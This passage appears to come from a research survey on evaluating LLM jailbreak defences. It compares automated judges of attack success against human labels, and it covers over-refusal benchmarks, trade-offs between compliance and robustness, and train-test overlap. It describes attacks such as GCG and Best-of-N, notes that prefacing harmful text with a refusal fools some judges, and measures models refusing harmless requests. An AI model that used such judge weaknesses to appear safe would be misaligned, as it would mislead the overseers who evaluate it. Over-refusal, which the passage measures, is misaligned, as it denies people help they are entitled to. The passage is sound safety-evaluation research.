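| HarmBench classifier | A version of Llama 2 13B fine-tuned for judging | A response that carries out the requested behaviour, even badly |
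| Llama Guard 3 | A safety classifier from Meta | A response that is unsafe |
| StrongREJECT | Checks for refusal, then rates how specific and convincing the answer is | A score above a cutoff, such as 0.5 |
| Prompted general model | A chat model with grading instructions | Whatever the instructions ask for |

StrongREJECT comes as either a set of instructions for a general model or a small fine-tuned model that produces the score directly. Evidence about one version may not apply to the other.

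Many papers leave the definition of harm to the judge. *What Counts as Attack Success?* (Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 76 papers on red teaming (testing models by attacking them). Only five developed their own definition of harm, and 23 gave none. Wan and colleagues separate whether the model did what was requested from whether the result could cause harm, two questions that judges tend to mix. For example, an absurd joke in reply to a request for fake news may satisfy the request without being able to deceive anyone.

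They also ran GCG on two Llama models with 520 requests each and gave the same responses to eight judges. The table shows ASR under five of the judges and under labels by one of the researchers.

| Judge | Llama 2 7B | Llama 3 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Human labels | 4.2% | 5.0% |
| Refusal phrases | 6.7% | 6.3% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 6.7% | 5.8% |
| HarmBench classifier | 4.4% | 1.9% |
| OpenAI Moderation | 3.5% | 7.7% |
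| GPT-4o with yes-or-no criteria | 4.4% | 4.6% |

Llama 3 looks safer under the HarmBench classifier and more vulnerable under OpenAI Moderation, a content filter, but human labels show little difference. The HarmBench classifier missed 16 of Llama 3's 26 harmful responses, and 14 of those answered requests for misinformation. OpenAI Moderation checks the response without the request, and 32 of the Llama 3 responses it wrongly flagged appear to be refusals, mostly of requests about bombs or weapons. Only the OpenAI Moderation gap remained statistically significant after the researchers corrected for multiple comparisons. Another annotator might have labelled some responses differently.

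The ASR also depends on the cutoff for success. One of the judges rated harm from 1 to 5. Counting scores of 3 or more as successes gave an overall ASR of 4.6%, while counting only scores of 5 gave 1.3%. Both conventions appear in published work.

A typographical detail in the judge can create a gap between models. In *Systematic Evaluation of Adversarial Jailbreaking Attacks and Defenses*, Niloy and Rahaman (2026) first judged responses by refusal phrases and length, which gave an ASR of 16.8% for Llama 3 8B and 40.8% for Llama 3.1 8B. A language-model judge that read the content gave 17.2% and 18.4%. The phrase list contained only straight apostrophes, so it missed refusals that Llama 3.1 wrote with curly ones. At least 49 of the 102 apparent successes against Llama 3.1 were such refusals, enough to account for about 20 of the 24 points between the models. The content judge's rates are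 provisional because Niloy and Rahaman had not validated it against human labels.

Giving every judge the same written definition may not solve the problem. *Safety is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not* (Alloula, Licini et al., 2026) tested 13 general and specialised judges and found that they rarely changed their verdicts when the definition of safety they were given differed from their existing one.

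### Accuracy against human labels

An early comparison favoured large general models. *JailbreakBench* (Chao, Debenedetti et al., 2024) tested six judges on 300 labelled examples, including 100 harmless ones chosen to resemble harmful ones. Llama 3 70B with custom instructions missed 5.5% of harmful responses and wrongly flagged 11.6% of harmless ones. The HarmBench classifier missed 12.7% and wrongly flagged 26.8%. A judge that looked for refusal phrases wrongly flagged 64.2% of harmless responses.

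Small general models can be much worse judges. *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?* (Gao, June 2026) tested the HarmBench classifier and three prompted models on the 596 responses that the classifier's developers had used to validate it. Three people had labeled each response. The paper's precision and recall figures imply that people considered 270 of the responses (45.3%) harmful. They also imply the share of responses that each judge flagged, which is shown below along with that share multiplied by the judge's precision.

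| Judge | Precision | Recall | Flagged | Flagged × precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench classifier | 83.5% | 97.4% | 52.9% | 44.1% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 81.0% | 64.8% | 36.2% | 29.4% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 94.0% | 17.4% | 8.4% | 7.9% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 88.9% | 5.9% | 3.0% | 2.7% |

The same responses would have an ASR of 53% in one paper and 3% in another. Qwen2.5 7B has the highest precision but misses more than four fifths of the harmful responses, so high precision alone is weak evidence that a judge measures ASR well. Gao didn't tune the instructions for the prompted models, and better wording might have raised their recall.

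Gao recommends multiplying ASR by precision to remove false positives. This gives 44.1% for the HarmBench classifier, close to the human figure, but makes the other judges' underestimates slightly worse. The product equals $\mathrm{TPR}\cdot p$, so it recovers the true rate $p$ only when recall is near 100%. Also dividing by recall would correct for successful attacks the judge missed, but precision and recall must be measured on responses like those in the evaluation.

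*An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (Mu, 2026) ran five judging procedures on a larger general model, with 27 billion parameters, and compared them with the HarmBench classifier. On 400 labelled responses, the classifier was 88.3% accurate, slightly less than the general model using StrongREJECT's instructions (89.5%). The general model reached 92.3% with JADES, which splits the request into weighted sub-questions and scores the answer to each. Gao's advice to prefer a dedicated classifier may therefore apply mainly to small prompted judges.

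A judge can be accurate overall and still report many false successes. Mu's other dataset contains 330 responses that aren't refusals, and people labelled 73 of them as successful jailbreaks. A judge using JailbreakBench's instructions was 85.5% accurate on this dataset, but one that labelled every attack a failure would have been 78% accurate. The JailbreakBench judge's precision was 64.7%, so more than a third of the successes it reported were false.

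The HarmBench classifier's error rates vary widely between datasets. The table combines results from three studies. The rates for Gao's data and for Wan and colleagues' data are calculated from their published figures.

| Responses | Harmful by human labels | Recall | FPR |
|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench validation set (Gao) | 45% | 97% | 16% |
| JailbreakBench judge set (Chao and colleagues) | 37% | 87% | 27% |
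| GCG on two Llama models (Wan and colleagues) | 5% | 56% | 0.6% |

Most of the responses in the last row are refusals, which any reasonable judge would mark as failed attacks, and this explains the low FPR. The annotators also used different definitions of harm, so not all of the variation comes from the classifier. Researchers can't simply use the error rates from an earlier paper to correct the ASR of a new defence.

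Writing style can change a judge's verdict even when the content stays the same. In *Know Thy Judge*, Eiras, Zemour and colleagues (2025) had a language model rewrite 100 responses as stories. A human annotator gave the rewritten responses the same labels as before, but the HarmBench classifier went from missing 12% of the harmful ones to missing 36%. Only 50 of the responses were harmful, so the increase is 12 responses. Llama Guard 3's miss rate hardly changed.

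Gao found that placing a refusal sentence before harmful text reversed 39% to 88% of the prompted models' correct verdicts, but only 0.4% of the HarmBench classifier's. A robustness method could teach a model to begin with a refusal without stopping it from answering afterwards. That method would look much better under a small prompted judge than under the classifier, and training against the same judge used for testing could reward this behavior.

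### Two judges on five million responses

Beyer and colleagues measured how much the choice of judge can change attack success rates (ASRs). They ran ten attacks on 25 models with 300 HarmBench behaviours and scored 5,269,564 responses with both the HarmBench classifier and the fine-tuned version of StrongREJECT. StrongREJECT gave lower ASRs, as its stricter definition would suggest. The gap varied, reaching 25 percentage points for some attacks and 24 for some models.

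Because the gap between the judges varies by model, it can change the rankings, even when the models share a base. Beyer and colleagues found that the gap differed clearly among four models derived from Mistral 7B. If the judges differ by 24 points on one defence and by 4 on another, and the defences tie under the HarmBench classifier, they will be 20 points apart under StrongREJECT.

The tests used many trials, which may have widened the gaps. The study shows that the two judges are not interchangeable, but without human labels it does not show which is closer to the truth. Both could be right if they define a successful attack differently.

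### The coin-flip result

*A Coin Flip for Safety*, from March 2026, reaches the harshest conclusion about judges, that they do only slightly better than chance in adversarial tests. The researchers ran direct requests, GCG, a variant of GCG that uses judge feedback, Best-of-N and PAIR on four models, using 100 HarmBench behaviours. The fine-tuned StrongREJECT judge scored the responses, and people labelled 6,642 of those that scored above 0.5, rating each from 1 to 5 and counting 3 or more as harmful. As in HarmBench, an attempt to comply counted as harmful even if the answer wouldn't work.

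For the main analysis, the researchers selected 2,746 of these responses so that half were harmful for every combination of model and attack. They tested four other judges on them. On responses to direct requests, the HarmBench classifier was right 45% of the time for Llama 3.1 8B and 58% for Gemma 27B, and changing its cutoff did not help much. JailJudge, another of the four, scored harmful responses from Llama 3.1 8B above harmless ones 48% to 64% of the time, depending on the attack. Random scores would do so 50% of the time.

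These figures measure judges' accuracy only on the responses that StrongREJECT flagged. That filter removed nearly all the plain refusals, which judges usually classify correctly, and the only harmless responses it kept were those StrongREJECT had misclassified. If an attack produces 10,000 responses and StrongREJECT flags 500, a second judge that is right on 55% of those and 99% of the rest has an overall accuracy of 96.8%. The near-chance result and the high accuracy in earlier validation studies can therefore both be correct.

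Balancing the sample between harmful and harmless responses makes 50% the score for guessing. That is sensible for testing whether a judge can tell the two apart, but real evaluations rarely have an even split. Balancing alone would not make a good judge perform at chance, so the low accuracy mostly reflects which responses passed the filter.

The result is still a problem for ASR, because flagged responses count as successes. The researchers report 1,437 harmful and 5,205 harmless responses among the 6,642, so 78% were harmless. They write that 78% were harmful, but the counts are probably right, because they also report that responses became rarer as the harm rating rose. If so, StrongREJECT's precision on the labelled responses was only 22%. This figure doesn't measure its precision in a typical evaluation, because the sample depends on how many responses the researchers labelled from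 each attack and model.

#### Correcting ASR by precision

*A Coin Flip for Safety* multiplied the attack success rate (ASR) by the judge's precision, which moved Best-of-N from first place to last. This correction removes some false successes. But people labelled only the responses the judge had flagged, so the researchers couldn't estimate how many harmful responses it had missed, and the corrected ASR may be too low.

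Multiplying ASR by precision also mixes units, because precision is measured per response and many-trial ASR is measured per behaviour. Suppose a judge flags ten responses for every behaviour, and each has an independent 22% chance of being harmful. Multiplying the ASR of 100% by 0.22 gives 22%, but the chance that at least one of the ten responses is harmful is $1-0.78^{10}$, or 92%. Multiplication works if the attack stops at the first flagged response and the precision estimate comes from such responses. Otherwise, it can understate the success rate of attacks that produce many flagged responses per behaviour.

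The example's assumption that the judge's errors are independent is optimistic, because a judge may misread every response to a particular behaviour in the same way. Without that assumption, the true rate could be anywhere between 22% and 92%. Labelling several flagged responses per behaviour would narrow this range, but a single precision figure can't. The drop in Best-of-N's ASR is good evidence that false positives had inflated it, but weaker evidence that Best-of-N is the least effective attack.

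Because the study included no models with robustness training, it also can't show whether judge errors favour CAT, LAT or circuit breakers.

### Errors that differ between models

Circuit breakers are the clearest case of a defence that affects the judge's accuracy. Beyer and colleagues cite a finding by Hughes and colleagues that judges have a higher false positive rate on circuit-breaker models than on the baselines. A likely reason is that the models' incoherent output is unlike the text judges were trained on. These false positives make circuit breakers look less robust than they are, particularly when an attack gets thousands of attempts.

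How much judge errors inflate the ASR seems to depend on the attack and the judge. When Limbach and colleagues checked results by hand, the ASR under inpainting fell by about two thirds, while Schwinn and Geisler's hand check found almost no false positives under their embedding attack. Judge errors also don't account for the weakness to Best-of-N, since Hughes and colleagues' ASR of 52% already excludes the false positives they found by hand.

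Automated judges can also exaggerate a gap between commercial models. In 2024, Guan and colleagues compared OpenAI's o1 with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet on the 313 harmful requests published with StrongREJECT. Beyer and colleagues reanalysed the results, using automated scores they read off a chart.

| | o1 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe responses, automated judge | 87.5% | 78.9% | 0.004 |
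| Safe responses, human labels | 92% | 90% | 0.38 |

The p-value is the probability of seeing a gap at least this large if the two models were equally safe. Most of the clear advantage that o1 appears to have under the automated judge disappears under human labels. The judge overstated the share of harmful responses by 11 percentage points for Claude and about 4.5 for o1. Even if it missed no harmful responses, it wrongly flagged about 12% of Claude's harmless responses and 5% of o1's, and a difference like that can reverse a ranking.

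The human labels don't show that the models are equally safe. Beyer and colleagues' standard error implies a 95% confidence interval for o1's advantage from about −2.5 to 6.5 points, so the test has too few requests to confirm or rule out a difference that small. Beyer and colleagues add that the original paper's overall conclusions remain well supported, because Guan and colleagues also used larger internal datasets.

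### Checking the judge on each defence

The most direct remedy is to have people label responses from every defence in the comparison. Beyer and colleagues suggest checking about 100 examples for each new attack or defence. The raters shouldn't know which defence produced a response or what the judge decided, since either could influence their labels.

In *Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention* (2026), for example, two people independently labelled 300 responses from the conditions that mattered to the paper's claims, without seeing the model, condition or judge's verdict. The judge, Llama Guard 3, agreed with their consensus on 94.8% of the 97 responses for which its verdicts were available. All five errors were false positives. The overall agreement rate doesn't show that these errors were unevenly distributed. In one control condition, the judge's verdicts gave an ASR of 32.3%,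 but the raters found far fewer jailbreaks.

A useful sample includes responses that the judge didn't flag. Let $m$ be the measured single-trial ASR, $a$ the share of flagged responses that people call harmful, and $b$ the share of unflagged responses that they call harmful. The corrected ASR is

$$p = m\,a + (1-m)\,b.$$

If the judge flags 20% of responses, and people find 80 of 100 flagged and 2 of 100 unflagged responses harmful, the estimated ASR is 17.6%. Multiplying the flagged share by precision alone would give 16%. A sample of 100 unflagged responses could plausibly contain two harmful ones even if the true rate were 7%. The corrected ASR would then be about 21.6%, so separating two defences that are a few points apart takes more than 100 labels each.

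In many-trial tests, collecting several flagged responses per behaviour also helps, as *A Coin Flip for Safety* recommends. If the judge's precision is 22%, one flagged response has a 22% chance of being a real jailbreak, while five have a 71% chance of including at least one if their errors are independent. People still need to read the responses, because the judge may have made the same mistake on all five. A comparison of defences has to use the same rule for each defence.

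#### Why agreement between judges is not enough

Beyer and colleagues also recommend reporting results under several common judges, such as the HarmBench classifier and StrongREJECT. If changing the judge reverses the ranking of two defences, that ranking is fragile. A consistent ranking could still be wrong, because the judges may make the same mistake.

*A Coin Flip for Safety* tested this by measuring how evenly its four judges split on each response. For several behaviours, the judges agreed almost unanimously but were consistently wrong according to the human labels. Averaging their scores also didn't produce a clear correlation with human ratings. The three judges with clear figures were right 51% to 59% of the time overall, but only 17% to 30% of the time on responses that all the other judges got wrong. If the judges' errors were independent, each judge's accuracy would have been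 about the same in both cases.

Judges may appear wrong on the same responses because they share training data or all rely on harmful-sounding language. But mistakes in the human labels would have the same effect, since judges that correctly agree on a response will all appear wrong if its label is wrong. The researchers reviewed 90 labelling assignments from outside annotators and agreed with 95% of them, which limits this problem but doesn't rule it out.

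Agreement among judges is more informative when most responses are easy to classify. In Wan and colleagues' study, all eight judges rated 918 of the 1,040 responses harmless. Llama Guard 3, one of the eight, missed only three of the responses that humans labeled harmful, so at most three of the 918 were harmful by those labels. Of the 48 harmful responses, 39 were among the 112 on which the judges disagreed. Sending such disagreements to human raters uses their time efficiently, provided they also check a sample of the unanimous verdicts.

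Researchers can also restrict the test to behaviours that judges classify reliably. In *A Coin Flip for Safety*, keeping only the 41 most reliably judged of the 100 behaviours raised the judges' average accuracy to 70%. That is still low, and the restriction changes what the test covers. For example, leaving out subtle propaganda because judges recognise it unreliably would make a defence that fails mainly on subtle propaganda look better.

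## Over-refusal and lost capability

A model that refuses every request has an attack success rate (ASR) of zero. Röttger, Kirk and colleagues (2023), in *XSTest*, describe such a model as harmless but useless. Refusing half of all requests at random would halve a model's ASR in a single-trial test without making it any better at recognising harm, and would also halve the share of harmless requests it answers. An ASR therefore means little without some measure of how useful the model still is.

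### Three separate costs

Robustness training can make a model refuse harmless requests, lose knowledge or reasoning ability, or give worse answers in ordinary conversation. Xhonneux, Sordoni and colleagues (2024) measured all three in *Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks*. They tested knowledge with MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects, and conversation with MT-Bench, which scores answers out of 10. They tested over-refusal by writing 40 harmless requests in the same commanding style as HarmBench's behaviours and counting refusals by hand. Besides CAT, they tested CAPO, a variant that replaces the retain set with a loss that discourages drift from the original model.

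| Model | MMLU | Harmless requests answered | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-Mini | 69.4% | 97.5% | 8.14 |
| Phi-3-Mini with CAT | 67.3% | 65% | 7.39 |
| Phi-3-Mini with CAPO | 67.2% | 90% | 7.53 |
| Gemma 2B | 38.9% | 100% | 5.76 |
| Gemma 2B with CAT | 38.3% | 100% | 4.64 |
| Zephyr 7B | 60.3% | 100% | 7.28 |
| R2D2 | 61.7% | 42.5% | 5.74 |

The costs don't always occur together. On Phi-3-Mini, the CAT and CAPO models had almost the same MMLU score, but the CAT model refused ten more of the 40 harmless requests than the CAPO model did. Gemma trained with CAT answered every harmless request and lost little on MMLU, but its MT-Bench score fell by more than a point. R2D2 scored higher than Zephyr on MMLU but refused more than half of the harmless requests. Zephyr is only an approximate baseline for R2D2, because they share a base model but were trained differently after that.

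### Why MMLU can miss over-refusal

Standard MMLU evaluations leave out the chat template, while safety evaluations include it. A model may therefore refuse readily with the template and still answer exam questions normally without it. Xhonneux and colleagues point out that this setup is unrealistic, because nobody switches the template off for harmless questions. A model cannot refuse on ARC, a set of multiple-choice science questions, because the evaluator compares the probabilities the model assigns to the listed answers and takes the highest.

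Adding the template to MMLU helps only a little in detecting over-refusal. With it, R2D2 refused 308 of 5,700 MMLU questions, or 5.4%, and Zephyr refused none. R2D2's rate is a warning sign, but it is far below the 57.5% of harmless requests that the model refused in the other test. The difference is probably due to wording. The harmful requests used in training are mostly commands, and exam questions rarely are. Xhonneux and colleagues noticed that R2D2 would refuse to tell a story when commanded to, but would tell one when asked politely. An over-refusal test therefore has to include requests that resemble harmful ones in some way.

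Despite this, Beyer and colleagues found that many papers on defences report only capability benchmarks.

### XSTest, OR-Bench and CoCoNot

XSTest contains 250 harmless prompts that Röttger and colleagues wrote by hand, 25 for each of ten types. Some use a dangerous word in a harmless sense, such as killing a computer process. Others are questions about violence in video games, the definition of a crime, or a fictional character's private information. The set also has 200 harmful prompts, most of them minimal edits of the harmless ones. Without the harmful prompts, a model that complied with everything would get a perfect score.

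Röttger and colleagues sorted responses by hand into full compliance, full refusal and partial refusal, in which the model might object to a question and then answer it. Without a system prompt, Llama 2 70B fully complied with 70.4% of the harmless prompts and partially refused another 15.6%, so its compliance rate is 70% or 86%, depending on whether partial refusals count as compliance. With its original system prompt, it fully complied with only 40.4%.

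Later papers score XSTest in other ways. *Robust LLM safeguarding via refusal feature adversarial training* (2024), which introduced ReFAT, used 100 held-out prompts and averaged the verdicts of three automated judges, so its compliance rates aren't directly comparable with rates from the full set or from human labels.

*OR-Bench* (Cui, Chiang and colleagues, 2024) is much larger, with 80,000 harmless prompts, including a hard subset of about 1,000, and a separate set of 600 harmful ones. The language model Mixtral generated harmful requests in ten categories and rewrote each into five prompts that should be harmless but still provoke refusals. Three other language models then voted on whether each rewritten prompt was safe. If they flagged a prompt as unsafe, a model with little safety training answered it, and the prompt stayed in the set if the answer was harmless.

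Cui and colleagues consider XSTest too easy for newer models and report that Llama 3 70B answers nearly all of its prompts. The same model refused 37.7% of the prompts in OR-Bench's hard subset. But robustness research mostly uses smaller models. In Hu and colleagues' tests, Llama 3 8B complied with only 66% of XSTest prompts before any robustness training, so XSTest can still distinguish between defences at that size.

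#### The dispute over ambiguous prompts

Beyer and colleagues object that many OR-Bench prompts aren't clearly harmless. Their example asks for an email resembling a phishing attempt, supposedly to learn the warning signs. Some developers would want a model to refuse this, and attackers often disguise requests this way. A defence trained to detect such disguises could score badly on OR-Bench because it works as intended. By contrast, XSTest's question about how to stab a balloon is clearly harmless.

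OR-Bench's error rates support part of this objection. Its three-model vote wrongly passed 16% of harmful prompts in a check against expert labels. If 10% of the rewritten prompts were harmful, which Cui and colleagues treat as an upper limit, 1.8% of those that passed would be harmful. Among 80,000 prompts, that is about 1,450, which is more than the number of prompts in the hard subset. The hard subset consists of prompts that several leading models refused. Those models presumably refuse harmful prompts more often than harmless ones, so mislabelled prompts are probably more common there than in the full set.

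Mislabeled prompts could also affect the best-known result from OR-Bench. Across 32 models, the rank correlation between refusal rates on harmful prompts and on hard harmless ones was 0.89. Cui and colleagues conclude that safety in most models comes with over-refusal. That is probably right, but if some of the "harmless" prompts are harmful, safer models should refuse them, which would strengthen the correlation.

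Ambiguous prompts are still worth testing, because refusing them can deny help to people with a good reason to ask, such as a shopkeeper who wants to know which shoplifting methods to watch for. It seems best to report these prompts separately from the clear cases. In *RefusalBench*, Brkic, Weidener and Jovanovic do something similar for biology, using 47 groups of three prompts. The prompts in each group frame the task the same way and differ only in risk (benign, borderline or dual-use).

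For the clear cases, Beyer and colleagues recommend extending XSTest or adopting the contrast set of CoCoNot, a 2024 dataset by Brahman and colleagues. The contrast set has 1,306 prompts similar to XSTest's, but no paper on defences had used it when they wrote. Its size would make estimates more precise. At a compliance rate near 50%, the 95% margin of error is about 6 percentage points with 250 prompts and under 3 with 1,306. The added prompts require little extra compute, since each needs only one response.

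#### How the choice of test changes the cost

The same defence can appear to cause little over-refusal on one test and much more on another. Zou and colleagues measured over-refusal on 500 harmless requests from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with ChatGPT. Circuit breakers raised the refusal rate from 2.2% to 6.2% on Llama 3 8B and from 2.0% to 3.4% on Mistral 7B. R2D2 refused 10.6% of the requests. When *Breaking Circuit Breakers* tested circuit breakers on OR-Bench's 80,000 prompts, the refusal rate rose from 4% to 38.5%.

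Both results can be correct. Most WildChat requests are far from the boundary between harmless and harmful, while every OR-Bench prompt is meant to be close to it. WildChat is therefore better for estimating how often an ordinary user would notice the change, and OR-Bench is better for estimating how far the boundary has moved. The boundary's movement matters more for understanding an improvement in ASR, because a model can resist attacks simply by refusing more requests.

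LAT shows a similar contrast. Sheshadri and colleagues had GPT-4 write harmless requests in the style of their harmful ones, and counted refusals by searching for set phrases. Their Llama 3 8B models complied with an average of 99.8% of these requests after LAT, compared with 100% before. On XSTest, the released LAT model complied with 44.4%, compared with 66.0% for the original. The prompts and probably the scoring differ between the two tests, so it isn't clear how much each contributes to the gap in results. The easier test had almost no room to show a difference, since the original model answered everything.

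### What DAT's comparison shows about utility

Hu and colleagues reported XSTest compliance alongside MMLU and the easy and challenging halves of ARC. These are their results for Llama 3 8B, as proportions:

| Method | XSTest compliance | MMLU | ARC-Easy | ARC-Challenge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No robustness training | 0.660 | 0.638 | 0.815 | 0.530 |
| CAT | 0.464 | 0.637 | 0.810 | 0.520 |
| LAT | 0.444 | 0.619 | 0.784 | 0.485 |
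| MixAT-GCG | 0.456 | 0.612 | 0.827 | 0.513 |
| DAT | 0.464 | 0.639 | 0.813 | 0.521 |

All four methods made the model refuse about 50 more of XSTest's 250 harmless prompts, while MMLU scores changed by less than 0.03. A reader who looked only at MMLU would miss the harm from CAT and DAT. LAT also lowered the ARC-Challenge score by 4.5 percentage points, so it seems to have reduced some reasoning ability as well. Models trained with circuit breakers scored 0.672 on XSTest, but their training data included XSTest. When *Reasoning as an Adaptive Defense for Safety* (2025) retrained them without it, compliance fell slightly for Llama and drastically for Mistral.

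CAT and DAT each complied with 116 of the 250 XSTest prompts, so different refusal rates on XSTest can't explain DAT's much lower ASR under inpainting or CAT's small lead under GCG.

The results for Qwen2.5 14B are more mixed. XSTest compliance fell from 0.748 to 0.544 with CAT, 0.464 with DAT and 0.388 with MixAT-GCG. DAT was both more compliant and more robust than MixAT-GCG, with a best-of-all ASR of 18% against 75%. DAT refused 20 more harmless prompts than CAT and lost more on ARC-Easy (4.6 points against 0.6), but CAT's best-of-all ASR was 93%. Most users who care about robustness would accept DAT's lower compliance and accuracy in exchange for its lower ASR.

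### Operating points and trade-off curves

Every trained model has an operating point, its combination of compliance with harmless requests and resistance to attacks. A training method has many possible operating points, because its settings can favour either one. If method $m$ with settings $h$ produces a model with compliance $C_m(h)$ and attack success rate $A_m(h)$, its trade-off curve is

$$A_m^*(c)=\min_{h:\,C_m(h)\ge c} A_m(h).$$

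For each compliance level $c$, the curve gives the lowest ASR the method can reach while keeping compliance at or above $c$. A method whose curve lies below another's at every $c$ is better on these two measures. If the curves cross, the ranking depends on how much compliance the user needs.

A system prompt can shift a model's refusal rates on both harmful and harmless prompts without any training. When Cui and colleagues added a system prompt telling four models to be both helpful and safe, GPT-3.5 refused about 35% more harmful prompts but also 55% more harmless ones. Mistral Large had a better trade-off, refusing about 20% more harmful prompts and only 10% more harmless ones. A robustness method should at least achieve a better trade-off than such a prompt.

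#### Moving along the curve

In DAT and CAT, the most direct way to adjust the balance between compliance and robustness is to change the retain weight, which multiplies the loss on the retain set. Raising it keeps the model closer to its original behaviour, which usually makes it more compliant and less robust.

The number of inner attack steps largely determines how strong the simulated attack is, since Hu and colleagues put practically no other limit on its strength. With more steps, the model learns to refuse across a wider region of embedding space, which is more likely to include harmless requests that resemble harmful ones. This is probably why stronger attacks in training tend to lower compliance.

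Xhonneux and colleagues trained seven versions of Gemma with CAPO, varying the size of the perturbation and the strength of the preference loss. Depending on these settings, some versions were highly robust but had no useful ability left, while others were slightly more capable than ordinary models but less robust. They measured usefulness with MMLU, so their results could still miss over-refusal.

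A comparison of two methods should match the compliance of the finished models rather than the training settings, because the same settings can produce different compliance. On Llama 3 8B, Hu and colleagues used a retain weight of 0.45 for DAT and 0.25 for CAT, and the two models had identical XSTest compliance. With equal weights, their compliance might well have differed.

#### DAT's curve and its limit

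Hu and colleagues varied the retain weight and the number of attack steps on Llama 3 8B and plotted XSTest compliance against robustness. DAT's curve was better than those of CAT and MixAT-GCG throughout. Even when tuned to comply almost as often as the original model, DAT was as robust as the earlier methods were at lower compliance. These curves are much stronger evidence than a single row in a table because they show that DAT's advantage isn't limited to one convenient setting.

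When they also increased the number of diffusion prompts per behaviour from 1 to 16, ASR fell from 54% to 22% while compliance stayed at about 0.4. Extra prompts therefore seem to improve the trade-off curve between robustness and compliance, whereas changing the retain weight mostly moves the model along it.

However, both experiments measured robustness only under inpainting, the kind of attack DAT trains on. DAT without embedding shifts had higher XSTest compliance than full DAT (0.536 compared with 0.464) and resisted inpainting better, so it would beat full DAT on both axes of this plot, even though Best-of-N breaks it on most behaviours. A curve based on best-of-all ASR would put full DAT far ahead of this version on robustness, and could also show whether full DAT's lead over CAT holds at high compliance.

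#### How a ranking can reverse

Suppose two papers each publish one model. Method A's model has an ASR of 10% and complies with 60% of harmless test prompts. Method B's model has an ASR of 20% and complies with 80%. A survey that lists only ASR would rank A first. Suppose another researcher then trains models with both methods at several retain weights and finds the following curves.

| Compliance | ASR of method A | ASR of method B |
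|---|---|---|
| 60% | 10% (published) | 12% |
| 70% | 22% | 15% |
| 80% | 38% | 20% (published) |
| 90% | 60% | 45% |

At 80% compliance, B is 18 percentage points better. A's apparent lead came mostly from refusing more. A is still slightly better at 60% compliance, so its paper made no false claim about its model. But B is the better method for anyone who needs a more helpful model.

Random refusal provides a rough check on such figures in single-trial tests. Randomly refusing a quarter of all requests to B's published model would reduce its compliance from 80% to 60% and its ASR from 20% to 15%. A's ASR of 10% is lower, so A has learned something about which requests to refuse. If A's ASR at 60% compliance had been 16%, it would have done worse than B with random refusals. The check doesn't work for many-trial attacks, which can get past random refusals by retrying.

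### Choosing where to compare

The fairest single comparison uses a compliance level that both methods can reach and that the researchers choose before seeing the ASRs. One sensible choice is the original model's compliance minus a small fixed loss, such as five percentage points. The comparison then measures how much robustness each method can add without making the model noticeably less helpful. None of the four adversarially trained Llama 3 models in Hu and colleagues' main table would qualify, since they all lost about 20 points on XSTest.

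Most methods need extra training runs to match compliance, because a researcher can't set it exactly in advance. Matching is easier for a classifier with an adjustable threshold. On Llama 3, for example, Zou and colleagues' probes and circuit breakers both refused 6.2% of WildChat requests. This controls well for ordinary use but doesn't guarantee equal refusal rates on borderline requests, where circuit breakers change the model most.

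Small test sets also limit how precisely researchers can match two models on compliance. A model that complies with 80% of 250 test prompts could plausibly comply with 75% or 85% of similar prompts. Method A's ASR rises by 16 points between 70% and 80% compliance, so a five-point error in that range could change its ASR by about eight points.

Sheshadri and colleagues look at the whole trade-off instead of one score because no single compliance level suits every deployment. A public chatbot that a stranger might use to plan an attack can reasonably refuse more often than an assistant for doctors or security researchers, whose legitimate questions often sound dangerous.

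A simple cost calculation makes the choice explicit. Let $\pi$ be the share of requests that are attacks, $u$ the share that are harmless but look suspicious, $H$ the cost of a successful attack and $R$ the cost of a needless refusal. If refusals matter only on the suspicious-looking requests, the expected cost per request is

$$\pi H\cdot\mathrm{ASR}+uR\,(1-C).$$

Of the two published models in the example, A has an ASR 10 points lower, but B complies 20 points more often with harmless requests that look suspicious. If one request in 1,000 is an attack and one in 100 is harmless but looks suspicious, A is the better choice only when a successful attack does more than 20 times as much harm as a needless refusal. If a tenth of harmless traffic looks suspicious, as it might for a security company, the threshold rises to about 200 times.

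Researchers who compare methods for general use can't know how harmful over-refusal and successful attacks would be in each developer's application. They can use the same attacks and judge to report attack success rate (ASR) at several compliance levels, and let each developer pick the relevant level. Someone choosing between two finished models needs only each model's ASR and compliance level, but a researcher claiming that one method is better needs results for both at enough compliance levels to show where the claim holds.

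## Overlap between training data and test suites

A comparison between two defences matched on compliance is still unfair if one of them was trained on part of the test. Training and testing can share harmful requests, an attack, the text an attack tries to elicit, the harmless prompts used to measure over-refusal, or a judge. Each kind of overlap can improve a different reported score, and the usual filters check only for repeated requests.

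### The same behaviours

A model trained to refuse a request under attack will probably resist later attacks on that request better than attacks on a request that wasn't in its training data. Training on similar requests can also help. When Zou and colleagues trained Llama 3 models on one category of harm each, every model was most robust in its own category.

A team that trains on one of the main test sets and tests on another can easily create overlap by accident, because the later sets draw on the earlier ones. AdvBench appeared in 2023, in the same paper as GCG. Mazeika and colleagues modelled HarmBench's 200 "standard" behaviours on existing sets, including AdvBench and the requests from a 2023 red-teaming competition, the Trojan Detection Challenge. Chao and colleagues then took 18 of JailbreakBench's 100 behaviours from AdvBench and 27 from HarmBench or the competition, and wrote the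 other 55 themselves.

| Method | Harmful requests in training | Filter or split |
|---|---|---|
| R2D2 | 180 GCG attacks, each with a target answer | HarmBench's rule against tuning on its test behaviours |
| CAT | HarmBench training behaviours | Training split |
| LAT | Requests that Mistral 7B wrote from AdvBench examples | One request from each cluster of similar ones, to vary the training set |
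| Circuit breakers | Requests from an uncensored model | Removal of requests worded like HarmBench's standard behaviours |
| DAT | 16 diffusion prompts for each of 100 HarmBench behaviours | Training split, with JailbreakBench as the test |

HarmBench's official split has 100 validation behaviours and 410 test behaviours. Mazeika and colleagues forbid developers to tune a defence on the test behaviours or on any that are semantically identical to them. Zou and colleagues used the validation set as intended, to choose their training settings. Hu and colleagues write that DAT's behaviours come from HarmBench's "training split", but the official split has no set by that name, so it isn't certain which 100 behaviours they used.

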